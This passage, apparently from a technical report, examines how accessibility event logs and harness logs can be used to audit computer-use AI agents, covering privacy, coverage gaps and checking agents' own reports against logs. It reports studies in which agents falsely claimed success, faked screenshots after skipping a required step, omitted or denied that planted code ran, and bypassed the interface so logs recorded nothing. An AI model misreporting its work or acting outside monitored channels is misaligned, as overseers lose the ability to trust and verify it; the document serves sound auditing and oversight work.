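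None of these pages describes a log that includes interface-level events such as focus, value or state changes. Microsoft's description of Windows 365 for Agents is the most specific. It lists prompts, tool usage and outcomes, correlated across Microsoft's security products. The list begins with "including", so the log may contain more. A recorded tool call may again be only a click at a pixel. A company that wants accessibility events from an agent's session should therefore plan to record them itself.

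### The privacy of people who share the desktop

On a shared desktop, a recorder set up to log the agent's activity also logs the person's. The object names in Scorpio Software's listings include a file path from the terminal's title bar and the title of a Notepad window. On the accountant's PC, object names might include the subject line of an email from a doctor or the name of a colleague in a private chat.

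A recorder for auditing would collect more, because it also looks up values. If the accountant writes a message and deletes it unsent, the log may contain the draft. The people the accountant is messaging are affected too, and they may not know that an agent is running on the accountant's computer. In the UIScope trial, ordinary work produced an average of about 1,000 interface events an hour.

The records that improve attribution also make the log more invasive. To show that the accountant did not tick "Verified", the recorder has to observe the accountant's mouse and keyboard, and a program that stores everything from a low-level keyboard hook is a keylogger. The recorder could instead keep only the time of each input and whether it was marked as software-generated. This would distinguish most of the accountant's typing from the agent's without storing which keys either pressed.

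Other ways to limit the recording cost the auditor something:

- The recorder can register for events from the accounting program alone. The accountant's emails then stay out of the log, but so does any email the agent sends.
- It can pause while someone is using the physical keyboard. But the agent may continue to act during the pause, and a disputed tick is most likely to fall in a period when both were active.
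- It can delete entries that don't match the harness log. The operator's software would then decide which evidence survives, and the first entries to go would be actions that the harness had failed to log.

A separate session avoids most of this conflict, because a recorder on the agent's desktop doesn't receive events from the accountant's. Some personal information will still get into the log. Microsoft lets an agent in the workspace request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. If the agent opens a letter from the accountant's bank while sorting the Downloads folder, the log may contain the letter's title and some of its text.

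## Which actions leave no event

An auditor can attribute a change to the agent only if the change appears in the log. Suppose an agent has to replace the account numbers of 30 suppliers. If it edits each supplier in the accounting program, the log should contain focus and value-change events for all 30. If it instead runs a script that updates the company's database, it can finish the job without using the program's controls, and the log may contain nothing about it, even though the recorder is working properly and has not been overloaded or tampered with.

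An accessibility event log can have three kinds of gap. An interface gap occurs when the agent operates a control but the recorder receives no event, or receives one without the contents. An action gap occurs when the agent bypasses the interface, for example by running a script. An effect gap occurs when the events arrive but the stored result differs from what they suggest, for example because a server rejected the change. An auditor can often prevent an interface gap by changing a setting or moving the recorder, but action and effect gaps usually require a different record.

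### Controls that raise no events

The simplest interface gap is the grid that the accounting program draws itself. If the developer hasn't described its cells to the accessibility layer, changing the supplier in row 14 leaves no value-change event in the log.

Self-drawn controls are common, but many are accessible. Hexacorn's *UI Anomalies*, a post on a computer-forensics blog, lists Microsoft Office, Firefox and Chrome among the programs that draw their own controls. The usual Windows request for a control's text mostly fails in such programs, so the blog's author turned to the accessibility interfaces instead.

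Yang and colleagues, who built UIScope, expect most popular applications to support accessibility, partly because US federal law requires it of software that federal agencies use. There is less reason to expect it of a program that a company wrote for its own use, such as one for running its warehouse.

### Screens within a window

A remote-desktop program shows another computer's screen in a window on the local computer. If the agent uses it to change an account number in an accounting program, the accounting program raises its events on the remote computer. A recorder on the local computer would probably receive events for the remote-desktop program's window and toolbar, but none for the account number field, because the remote-desktop program only displays a picture of it.

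The solution is to run the recorder on the remote computer, as *A11y-CUA Dataset* did. Eleven of its 16 participants worked remotely, using TeamViewer or JAWS Tandem to control the research team's laptops. The recorder ran on those laptops, where it could look up the name and type of each control. On the participants' own computers, it would presumably have found little more than the remote-access program's window.

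A canvas is an area of a web page where a script draws shapes directly, as on some design and mapping sites. The accessibility tree contains objects for those shapes only if the site's developers add them. If an agent moves a wall in a floor plan, the tree may stay the same. Chromium infers most of its events from changes in the tree, so the move may produce no event. Moving the recorder to another computer wouldn't help, because no other computer has a better description of the wall.

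Password fields leave a smaller gap, because only the value is missing and the action still counts toward coverage. If an agent sets a new password for a supplier's website, the log can't show whether it used the one from the company's password manager or made one up.

### Web pages and the accessibility switch

The evidence on web pages seems to conflict. UIScope read individual elements of pages in Chrome, including the hidden "Transfer" button in the phishing example. *A11y-CUA Dataset* reports that system-level interfaces capture only a browser's outer controls, such as its tabs and address bar, and miss changes within the page.

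A11y-CUA compares how sighted people and blind or low-vision people use computers, which required a detailed record. Eight people from each group each performed the same 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as adding a frying pan to an online shopping cart or making a chart in Excel. The recordings last 40.4 hours and contain 158,325 events. About three quarters of these are mouse and keyboard actions, so the total isn't comparable with the number of accessibility events in the UIScope trial.

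Their recorder combined three sources:

- *Input hooks* captured clicks, scrolling and keypresses. With each action, the recorder stored the application, the window and the control involved, which it looked up through UI Automation.
- *UI Automation snapshots* stored the names, roles and states of the controls on the screen.
- *A Chrome extension* placed a script in every web page. The script reported typing, focus changes and page loads to a program on the same computer, along with the structure of the page.

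This combination covers some of the interface gaps. The recorder noted a drag whenever the pointer moved at least six pixels with a button held down, and recorded its start and end points, so it didn't depend on applications to raise drag-and-drop events. A click on a grid that the application doesn't describe would still leave an entry with the pointer's position.

#### Why both results can be right

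Chrome runs each web page in a separate process, usually one per tab, and for security it blocks these processes from communicating with the operating system. Chromium's *Accessibility Technical Documentation* confirms that they therefore cannot send accessibility events, which fits the explanation in *A11y-CUA Dataset*. The browser's main process can instead keep a copy of the page's accessibility tree and send the events itself, but to save computing time, it does so only if it detects assistive technology or someone has switched the feature on.

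Current Chromium documentation describes separate settings for the browser's own interface and for page content. If only the first is on, a recorder can detect the tabs and the address bar, as A11y-CUA reported. If both are on, it can also detect buttons and fields in the page, as UIScope did. Neither paper reports which settings were active, so this explanation for their different results is likely but unconfirmed.

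The settings may have differed between the blind and sighted participants in A11y-CUA. Blind participants used screen readers, which Chrome normally detects, so page content may have been available through UI Automation in their sessions. Sighted participants did not need screen readers, so the same content may have been missing from theirs. The extension gave the researchers the same kind of web record for both groups.

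#### Switching page content on

A recorder can't assume that Chrome will recognize it as assistive technology. The technical documentation describes this test for Windows:

1. Chrome raises a system alert event with a special object ID.
2. An assistive program that receives the event asks Chrome for the object with that ID.
3. Chrome takes the request as a sign that assistive technology is running and turns on full accessibility support.

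A recorder that registers only for focus and value changes would never receive the alert. One that only stores each event's seven parameters would receive it but never request the object. In both cases, Chrome could leave accessibility for page content switched off, and the log would contain few or no events from the website the agent used. Chromium's current documentation mentions other detection methods, including heuristics, so Chrome may still switch it on for a recorder that fails this test.

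Chrome sometimes doesn't detect assistive technology until after the user has interacted in some way, according to a comment in Chromium's source code, so a recorder that relies on detection could miss the agent's first clicks on a page. Starting Chrome with the option `--force-renderer-accessibility` is safer because it turns on accessibility for page content without waiting for detection. The source code also includes a version of this option limited to form controls, so the operator should choose the complete one and note the choice in the log.

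Background tabs can cause a similar delay. When someone turns on accessibility for page content, Chromium doesn't apply the change to hidden tabs until they become visible. An agent that uses a script to fill in a form in a background tab might finish before that tab produces any accessibility data.

The browser's version matters too. Before Chrome 138, programs that used UI Automation received Chrome's data through a translation layer in Windows. Beaudry (2025), in *Native UI Automation for Windows in Chromium*, blames this layer for delays and reduced reliability. Chromium-based browsers now support UI Automation directly by default. UIScope's results from 2020 predate this change, and a company should test its recorder again after a major browser update.

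Firefox made a similar change. *Intent to ship* (Teh, 2025) announced a plan to turn on UI Automation by default from version 143. One setting enables it unless Firefox detects an incompatible program, so whether a recorder receives UI Automation events could depend on what other software is installed.

#### Desktop applications built from web pages

Desktop programs built with Electron, such as some chat applications and code editors, have the same switch. Electron is a framework that packages web pages and a copy of Chromium as a desktop program. According to Electron's *Accessibility*, these programs turn on accessibility features automatically when they detect assistive technology, and developers can also turn the features on in code.

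On macOS, automatic detection used to cause problems for tools other than VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. Electron's *Special attribute for macOS accessibility #7206* describes Electron applications as inaccessible unless VoiceOver was running, and proposes a separate attribute that other programs could set. According to Electron's documentation, outside software can now turn on the accessibility features.

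If nobody turns on accessibility events in an Electron chat application and an agent uses it to send a customer's details to the wrong colleague, the log might show that the chat window came to the front but not the recipient or the message. Sending a test message before the agent starts would reveal this gap.

### Work that bypasses the interface

An agent can run a shell command, which is a written instruction to the computer, without using a graphical control. A command can rename a folder of invoices, edit a spreadsheet file or send a request to a supplier's server. None of these actions moves the keyboard focus or activates a button, so there is no reason for an application to raise an event unless it displays the result.

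#### How much desktop work needs the interface?

OSWorld, a widely used test of computer-use agents, gives a rough idea of how much desktop work an agent could do with commands instead of clicks. Its 361 tasks take place on a Linux desktop and include editing a photo and adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI, a research group, found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal. For another 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts could replace much of the intended clicking. One person classified every task and another reviewed a random sample, so the figures depend partly on judgment.

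In one task in the second group, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can edit the file with a Python script instead. OSWorld accepts the result because it checks only the final state. An event log might show the spreadsheet open throughout, with no sign that any cell had changed.

Epoch AI's figures concern what the tasks allow. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent could do without seeing the screen. They gave GPT-5.5 the OSWorld tasks twice, once with a command line and no screenshots, and once with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. An AI judge scored both runs by the same standard.

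| Application | Passed with the command line | Passed with the graphical interface | Average steps, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 and 30.3 |
| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 89.4% | 82.6% | 12.1 and 27.7 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 and 27.6 |
| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% | 24.2 and 28.2 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 and 24.7 |
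| All OSWorld tasks tested | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 and 29.0 |

The command-line agent passed slightly more tasks in about half as many steps. The share of tasks that would leave no events may be lower than 79.1%, because some of the agent's successes in Chrome used the browser's debugging interface, which can change a page that is open on the screen. If accessibility support was on, the changed page could raise events, and the log would contain the result of the command but not the command itself.

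Other comparisons are more favorable to the graphical interface. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. The best screen-based agent passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent 48.2%. But the command-line figure rose to 69.3% after the researchers added to the agent's skills, which are prepared commands for operating the applications. Command-line agents will therefore probably handle more desktop applications as developers write more of these commands.

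Speed is another reason to use the command line. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a command-line agent averaged 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 and 622 seconds for two agents that used the graphical interface. The graphical agents passed more tasks, so a developer who wants both speed and reliability has good reason to offer both methods.

#### Agents that mix commands and clicks

Many newer agents can switch between the two methods within one task. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that chooses from a single list of actions, including mouse clicks, scrolling and shell commands.

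*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) found that commands made up 40.7% of its agent's actions on a revised version of OSWorld and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks. In one example, the agent had to find a photo of a particular city. It used a script to combine all the candidates into one image, looked at that image, and then returned to the graphical interface for the editing.

If the same proportions applied to the actions an auditor cares about, and no command left an event, the log would cover at most 59.3% of those actions on the first set of tasks and 44.9% on the second. Actual coverage could be higher, because many commands only read files or prepare material for the agent to look at, as in the photo example. It could also be much lower, because one command can change 30 account numbers, while changing one by hand may take several clicks and keystrokes.

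Li and colleagues also created 114 tasks that require both the graphical interface and the command line, such as spotting a fault on a monitoring dashboard and then correcting a configuration file. The best runs had a median of 16 switches between them. An event log of such a run would alternate between detailed stretches and gaps, and the agent might make its most important changes during the gaps.

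Some agents are restricted to the graphical interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that such agents typically produce the main official results for OSWorld 2.0. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) deliberately focuses on graphical work, but says that only 34% of the public tasks in another test, Agents' Last Exam, name graphical software as the primary tool. The size of the action gap therefore depends heavily on the agent's tools and the type of work.

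Removing the command-line tool from the harness reduces this gap but may not eliminate it. Epoch AI saw some models download Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness had no separate tool for running code. An agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. Windows has a class of WinEvents for changes in console windows, so the log might contain traces of the typed command, but it would lack an event for each file that the command changed.

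#### Clicks sent through a shell

The name of a tool in the harness log doesn't always show whether an action bypassed the interface. In *HybridCUA* (2026), the agent sends everything through a tool called bash, which normally runs shell commands. Some requests contain ordinary commands, while others contain a few lines of Python that move the mouse and click. The paper classifies the second kind as graphical actions.

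A bash command can simulate a click on Save, which can activate the button and leave events like any other click. An auditor who assumed that "bash" entries never leave events might overlook useful evidence or wrongly attribute the press on Save to a person.

#### A required step that the agent skipped

Bypassing the interface can itself break a rule. Li and colleagues set a task that required the agent to reorder five sections of a document by dragging them in LibreOffice Writer's Navigator panel, and to provide screenshots of the panel during the drag. GPT-5.5 unpacked the document file, rearranged the sections in the underlying text and repacked it. It then displayed three other dialog boxes and labeled the screenshots of them "Navigator panel".

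An event log would probably have contained the fake dialog boxes but no dragging in the Navigator. The missing events would be convincing evidence that the agent didn't drag anything there only if the auditor had already checked that Writer raises events for such a drag. Otherwise, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent never made the drag or Writer failed to report it.

#### Requests to other computers

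An agent can also send a request directly to a server, for example to change a delivery address through a supplier's API. The event log would contain nothing about the request unless an open page later displayed the new address.

Network activity and interface activity are only loosely connected, even in an ordinary browser. Yang and colleagues loaded popular websites in Chrome, performed a typical action such as playing a video, and then left each site alone for an hour. Of the 436 sites they monitored successfully, most soon stopped opening new connections, but about one in ten kept opening them for periods totaling more than five minutes. Nobody was using the interface during that hour, so a connection without a matching interface event is weak evidence that an agent acted without using the interface.

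### When the screen and the result differ

In the invoice example, pressing Save didn't prove that anything was saved, and the same is true on a website. If the agent's session has expired, the server may reject a new account number while the page keeps showing it.

The screen can also show an older version of a document than the one in the stored file. In another case from *WeaveBench*, GPT-5.4 used a script to change a document and then opened it in LibreOffice Writer to check the result. Writer still showed the old text because it had kept an earlier version in memory. The agent concluded that its change had failed and repeated the procedure, overwriting the correct file with an outdated one. An auditor who read the text from Writer's accessibility objects could also have concluded that the first change had failed.

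An agent could also open the correct menu, choose a filter and press OK, producing an event at every step, without changing the image. In GIMP, OSWorld's own check accepted some supposed edits whose images were pixel-for-pixel identical to the originals. Li and colleagues' AI judge rejected them.

Other consequences occur after the agent has finished. Suppose that on Friday it schedules a payment for Monday. The log may show the amount, the date and the press of the Schedule button. On Monday, the bank may make the payment, refuse it for lack of funds or hold it for a fraud check. None of these outcomes has to raise an event on the agent's desktop, which may not be running.

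### What the log shows for each type of action

The table below assumes the recorder is running and has registered for all the relevant events. "Documented" means technical documentation or a published study supports the entry. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the events work, but no test of that case supports it.

| What the agent does | What the event log shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
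| Presses a standard button | The act, as an invoked event | Documented by Microsoft |
| Types into a standard text box | Only the result, as a value change | Documented by Microsoft |
| Types into a standard password field | Only the result, without the value | Documented by Microsoft and Yang and colleagues |
| Edits a cell in an undescribed, self-drawn grid | Nothing about the cell; at most, events for the surrounding window | Documented by Microsoft |
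| Drags a file onto a folder | The act if the application raises drag events; otherwise, perhaps only the result | Events documented by Microsoft; the result is inferred |
| Edits a web form with page accessibility on | Usually only the result, as changes in the page | Documented by Chromium |
| Edits a web form with page accessibility off | Nothing within the page; perhaps the browser's outer controls | Documented by Chromium and *A11y-CUA Dataset* |
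| Moves a shape on an undescribed canvas | Nothing about the shape | Inferred |
| Works in a remote desktop, with the recorder on the local computer | Nothing about the remote controls | Inferred |
| Works in a remote desktop, with the recorder on the remote computer | The same as for local work on that computer | Inferred; *A11y-CUA Dataset* documents lookups of controls in this arrangement |
| Sends a simulated mouse click through a shell tool | The same as for any other simulated click | Inferred from the description in *HybridCUA* |
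| Types a command into a visible console window | Changes in the console; nothing about the files unless another program displays them | Console events documented by Microsoft; the rest is inferred |
| Runs a command without a window | Nothing, unless an open program displays the result | Inferred |
| Edits a file directly while a program has it open | Nothing, or only the result if the program reloads the file | Inferred |
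| Sends a request directly to a server | Nothing, or only the result if an open page updates | Inferred |
| Presses Save, but the server rejects the change | The act; the rejection only if the page reports it accessibly | Inferred |
| Schedules a payment that the bank later refuses | The act of scheduling; nothing about the refusal | Inferred |

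## Checking an agent's own account against the event log

An agent that has corrected 30 suppliers' account numbers might report, "I updated all 30 suppliers, saved every entry and changed nothing else." An auditor can check each of these claims against the event log. How much a match or a mismatch proves depends on how often such reports are wrong and how reliably the accounting program raises events. The auditor should also read the harness log, which usually contains far more detail than the report.

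### What the harness log contains

Cua's *Tracing API* documents the harness log in a toolkit for computer-use agents. For every call to the computer, the toolkit stores the method, its arguments, the result, any error and the time. It also takes a screenshot after actions such as clicks and typing. The example entry is a left click at (100, 200) with no result, no error and "success" set to true. Like the "OK" in Anthropic's guide, "success" presumably means only that the call went through.

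The toolkit can also store copies of the accessibility tree, but this option is off by default. The model's reasoning goes into a separate record called a trajectory, so an auditor needs both files.

An event log can fill some of the gaps in such a trace. For privacy reasons, Cua stores only the length of clipboard contents. If the agent copied an account number from an invoice and pasted it, the auditor might have to read the number off a screenshot, whereas an event log could contain it as the field's new value. The trace includes whatever the agent typed, including passwords, but the event log does not include passwords because Windows does not give a recorder the value of a password field.

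#### Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, is a deployed example. By default, it stores detailed computer-use logs in Dataverse, Microsoft's database service for business applications. According to Microsoft's documentation, the logs record each action's type, coordinates and time, with a screenshot for each step. They also list the websites and applications the agent accessed, the credentials it used, the machine and its login, and how often the agent requested help from a person. A transcript shows the model's reasoning messages alongside the screenshots.

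How much of this an auditor will find depends on the settings:

| Setting | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | All data | Data without screenshots; "Minimal", which currently does the same |
| Retention | 7 days | Up to about 64 years, or forever |
| Export to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service | Optional | Once on, runs appear there as "CUAOperation" |

Seven days is short for a payment dispute. If the agent enters a wrong account number on 1 December and the supplier asks about its missing money on 5 January, the detailed log will be gone unless somebody changed the default. The transcript may still help, because it includes basic logs and screenshots and these settings don't affect it.

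In February 2026, Microsoft promoted the logging options as a way to "retain a defensible compliance trail". That claim is reasonable for someone who doubts the model, since the platform writes the log, but less convincing for someone who doubts the company using the agent, since that company chooses how detailed the log is and how long it is kept. According to Microsoft's slides, only the agent's owner can access the screenshots and messages in the agent's history, so an outside auditor would have to request them from the party being audited.

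Platform logs can also be incomplete by accident. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio failed to log some of the administrative actions it was documented to log. The lab reported four kinds of event to Microsoft, and two of them still didn't appear consistently in later tests. The gaps involved changes by administrators, not steps in a computer-use run, but they are a good reason to test a platform's log before relying on it.

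### What the trace has and events lack

An event log can show that the account number now ends in 7731, but not why. The agent's trace may show that it misread a blurred invoice, or that it followed an instruction in a supplier's email. For an auditor, the misreading is a mistake, while the emailed instruction may be fraud by an outsider.

The model's reasoning can even contradict its final report. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), a paper about detecting failures while an agent is still working, quotes an agent that failed a desktop task. During the run the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," but it then declared the task done. Accessibility events could not have revealed this contradiction.

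The same trace helps to explain such claims. The agent worked in stages, and an early stage decided whether a task was possible. For the later stage, the developers instructed the model not to second-guess that decision and to declare failure only after unrecoverable errors. The early stage wrongly approved seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the model noted in its reasoning that the task was impossible but deferred to the earlier decision. The developers' instructions were partly responsible, but an auditor who read only the events and the final report would have blamed the model alone.

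Failed attempts are also easier to find in the harness log than in the event log. If the agent clicks five times on a grayed-out Save button, the accounting program may raise no event, but the harness log would contain five clicks at the same coordinates. Together with the screenshots, the coordinates also show what was under the pointer, which helps if the button has a misleading accessibility name.

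The screenshots also show what the model could have seen before it acted. *EnvOS* notes that delivery records can establish that a screenshot reached the model, but not that the model attended to it. If a screenshot contained the warning "Account details changed recently" and the agent paid anyway, the auditor knows that the warning was available to the model, but not whether the model took it into account.

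A harness may also keep its records in more than one place. In the system that Kumar and colleagues studied, the outer program logs one line per step, and a step ends only when the agent needs the mouse or keyboard, so many shell commands and file reads can run within a single step. An auditor with only this log could miss a command that changed all 30 account numbers, so the record of individual model calls matters too.

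### How far reports depart from what agents did

Most of the measurements come from coding agents, whose tool calls are easy to log and compare with their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) covers 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with such agents on their own projects. For each session, the study compares what the agent said it would do, what it did according to the log, and what its final message said it had done. To make the three comparable, the study reduces each to a sequence of actions drawn from six types, such as reading, writing and running a command.

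| Measure | Definition | Average | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to | 0.906 | 5,115 |
| Recoverability | How well an AI model could reconstruct the logged action types from the report alone (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.202 | 5,289 |
| Divergence | Share of the plan that does not appear in the log in the planned order | 0.357 | 2,646 |
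| Abandonment | Share of planned steps that the agent never carried out | 27.7% | 2,646 |
| Repair | The report's similarity to the plan minus its similarity to the log | 0.105 | 2,327 |

The omission figure sounds worse than it is. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. A session with those numbers would have an omission rate of at least 55/59, or about 0.93, however honest the report. Most developers presumably want a short summary. The figure is mainly useful to auditors as a reason not to treat a step's absence from the report as suspicious in itself.

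Repair measures how much closer an agent's report is to its plan than to the event log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the test, then reports that it did all three. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or 0.33. A negative value would mean that the report was closer to the log.

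Median repair across all sessions was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But repair rose with divergence, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret as reports drifting back toward plans the agents had abandoned. This pattern follows partly from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order, so any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and repair can't be positive. The drift may well be real, but the correlation probably overstates it. An auditor can still use the idea with little effort by first checking claims that repeat a step from the agent's plan.

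#### False claims

Some claims in those sessions were unsupported. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no push.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI model to count such claims and got a rate of 35.3%. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model accepted 67% of the claims in the sample, while the human coder accepted only 36%. They therefore draw no conclusions from the rate. An auditor who plans to use an AI model to compare reports with logs should also check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

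Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a more reliable estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from the same collection of sessions, compared them with the records by hand, and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

They also classified 339 false or unsupported claims from cases where the agent backed down after a user challenged it. In 69.3%, the agent overstated its success, for example by announcing that a fix worked when it did not. Only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. An event log is better at showing actions than at showing whether they achieved their purpose, so it may be less useful for checking the most common kind of false claim. The proportions may be skewed, though, because users notice a program that still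 crashes more readily than a step the agent never took.

Another 3.8% attributed real work to the wrong object. In one case, an agent edited a list on a settings page but reported making the change in the part of the interface the user had asked about. The equivalent in the accounting program would be entering the right number for the wrong supplier. An event log could expose that error if the window title or the control's name identifies the supplier.

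Agents also overstate how thoroughly they have looked at something. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its report. The tasks were designed to demand thoroughness, and the paper warns against applying these rates to other work.

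A claim such as "I checked all 30 entries" is partly testable. Opening an entry usually moves the focus or changes the selection, so an event log could show that the agent opened only 22, but not whether the agent read those 22 properly.

#### An unreported security problem

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with a record that the agents could not edit. When a Python program loads a standard module, Python may look in the current folder first and run a file with the module's name instead. The researchers planted such a file in each agent's workspace and asked the agent to do a routine data-processing task. The file wrote a harmless marker to disk and passed on the real module, so the task still worked. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the relevant files.

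Across 90 trials with 15 models, the planted code ran in 62 trials, and the final report mentioned the security issue in only 13 of those 62. Three of the 13 reports denied that the code had run, but the outside records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials.

In 16 of the 62 trials, the agent never expressed any awareness of a risk, so any omission from its report may not have been deliberate. In the other 46 it did express some awareness, but in at least 33 of those its report didn't mention the risk. The user had asked for a data summary, so an agent could have considered the planted file irrelevant, but most users would want to know that unknown code had run on their computer.

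In ten of the 62 trials, the agent had also deleted or overwritten the marker file by the end, possibly just while tidying up. An investigator who looked only for an intact marker would have missed those executions.

The trials covered one harness and a small set of tools, with three attempts per model in each of two versions of the test. They are good evidence that false denials occur, but there are too few trials to estimate how often.

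#### What carries over to desktop agents

The agents in these studies mainly wrote code or used command-line tools. Their logs contain named commands and files, so a claim like "I ran the tests" is easy to check. Claims are harder to check against a desktop harness log, which may contain only clicks at coordinates. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered two graphical-interface datasets for a comparison, but one recorded actions without any text from the agent, and they did not process the other in time. Their omission and repair rates therefore apply only to coding agents.

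Desktop agents also tend to claim success when they fail. Kumar and colleagues tested a desktop agent on 361 OSWorld tasks. It failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those failures. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it. A weaker agent declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily more likely to report its failures. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a system that split desktop work among several agents failed 125 tasks and reported success in 111 of them.

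Kumar and colleagues found that agents' completion claims were less reliable in longer runs. Claims made within the first ten steps were correct 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after more than fifty steps. An auditor with limited time should start with the long runs.

An agent's false account often has an innocent explanation. Zhou and colleagues observed graphical agents that went through a plausible series of menus and dialog boxes, then declared success without checking whether the file had been saved. Such an agent would report each click truthfully but still be wrong about the result.

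### Four possible outcomes

Comparing one possible action with both the report and the event log gives one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed and logged | The agent did what it reported | A person or program caused the event, the control had a misleading name, the action had no effect, or the agent's code raised a false event |
| Claimed but not logged | The application raised no event, or the recorder missed it | The agent never acted, or acted on something else |
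| Logged but not claimed | The report left out a routine step, or someone else caused the change | The agent left out a step that breaks a rule |
| Neither claimed nor logged | Nothing happened | The agent acted outside the interface and did not mention it |

#### Claimed and logged

A match between the agent's account and the event log supports the claim that the agent acted, but it may not show what the action achieved. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes a task in which an agent has to return an item to an online shop and receives a forged success message. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, got the message and finished without checking the order's status. An event log could have confirmed that the agent pressed the button, but an auditor would have been wrong to conclude from this that the return had gone through.

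A claim such as "I saved the entry" needs the same caution because, as in the invoice example, the event log can be evidence that Save was pressed but not that the entry was saved.

#### Claimed but not logged

*OSReward* (2026), which tests AI models that judge computer-use runs, describes an agent whose narration included a required `git status` command that never appeared in the terminal. Here its absence was evidence against the agent's claim, because a command typed into a visible terminal should appear there.

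Often an auditor has less reason to expect an action to appear in the log. *SCOUT* (2026) instructs an AI judge of computer-use tasks that "Absence of proof that the agent acted is NOT proof of failure." The judge may have looked in the wrong place, for example. Similarly, when an application does not reliably raise events, a missing event does not prove that the agent didn't act.

The next place to check is the harness log. If it contains a click on Save at the right time, the agent at least tried to save, but the click may not have worked. Pillai and colleagues list several reasons why a screenshot may not reflect an action, including slow rendering, an incomplete save and background processes. A later screenshot may show whether the save succeeded.

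If the log from the agent's own harness has no click either, that is much stronger evidence against the agent's report than a missing accessibility event alone. This assumes that the harness keeps every log entry, which SWE-agent did not.

#### Logged but not claimed

The most common mismatch will be an event that appears in the log but not in the agent's account, since agents describe only a small part of their work. An auditor doesn't have time to treat every unreported focus change as concealment. It is more practical to decide before opening the log which actions an honest report should have mentioned, such as payments, deletions, sent messages and changes to bank details.

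A single event can contradict an explicit denial. The agent in the opening example reported that it had "changed nothing else". A logged deletion of a warning message would contradict this if the auditor could rule out the accountant and the email program as its cause.

#### Neither claimed nor logged

Comparing the agent's report with the event log cannot reveal actions missing from both. The module-shadowing trials show that such actions occur. In 49 of them, the planted code ran and the agent's report did not mention the issue. An accessibility event log would very probably have missed the execution too, because loading a Python module does not change a control on the screen. The researchers knew about these executions only because they had also monitored the file system.

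#### Keeping the report out of the reconstruction

The auditor should reconstruct the agent's actions from the events before reading the agent's own account. People can easily read an ambiguous event the way the account suggests, and AI models have a similar weakness. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave AI judges the transcripts of customer-service agents and asked them whether each agent had completed its task. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, such as one announcing a refund that was not in the database. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65.

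Advani also found that just under half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks ended with a false claim of success, compared with only 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, a simulated customer could check the state of the device independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the result, although the tasks differed in other ways. It is unknown whether an event log would have the same effect, and it probably wouldn't if nobody looked at it until weeks later.

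### How much a missing event proves

Suppose the agent reports that it changed one supplier's account number, and the log has no value-change event for that field. How far this should lower the auditor's confidence depends on two probabilities:

- *c* is the chance that a real action leaves its event. This is the log's coverage for that type of action.
- *f* is the chance that a matching event appears although the agent did not act, perhaps because the accounting program filled in the field.

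If the agent acted, the chance of finding no event is 1 − c. If it didn't, the chance is 1 − f. By Bayes' rule, a missing event multiplies the odds that the action happened by

(1 − c) ÷ (1 − f)

In this invented example, f is 0.02 and nine in ten of the agent's claims of this kind are true, so the odds before opening the log are 9 to 1. If c is 0.95, the multiplier is 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.051. The odds drop to about 0.46 to 1, a probability of 0.31. If c is only 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.51 and the odds drop to about 4.6 to 1, a probability of 0.82.

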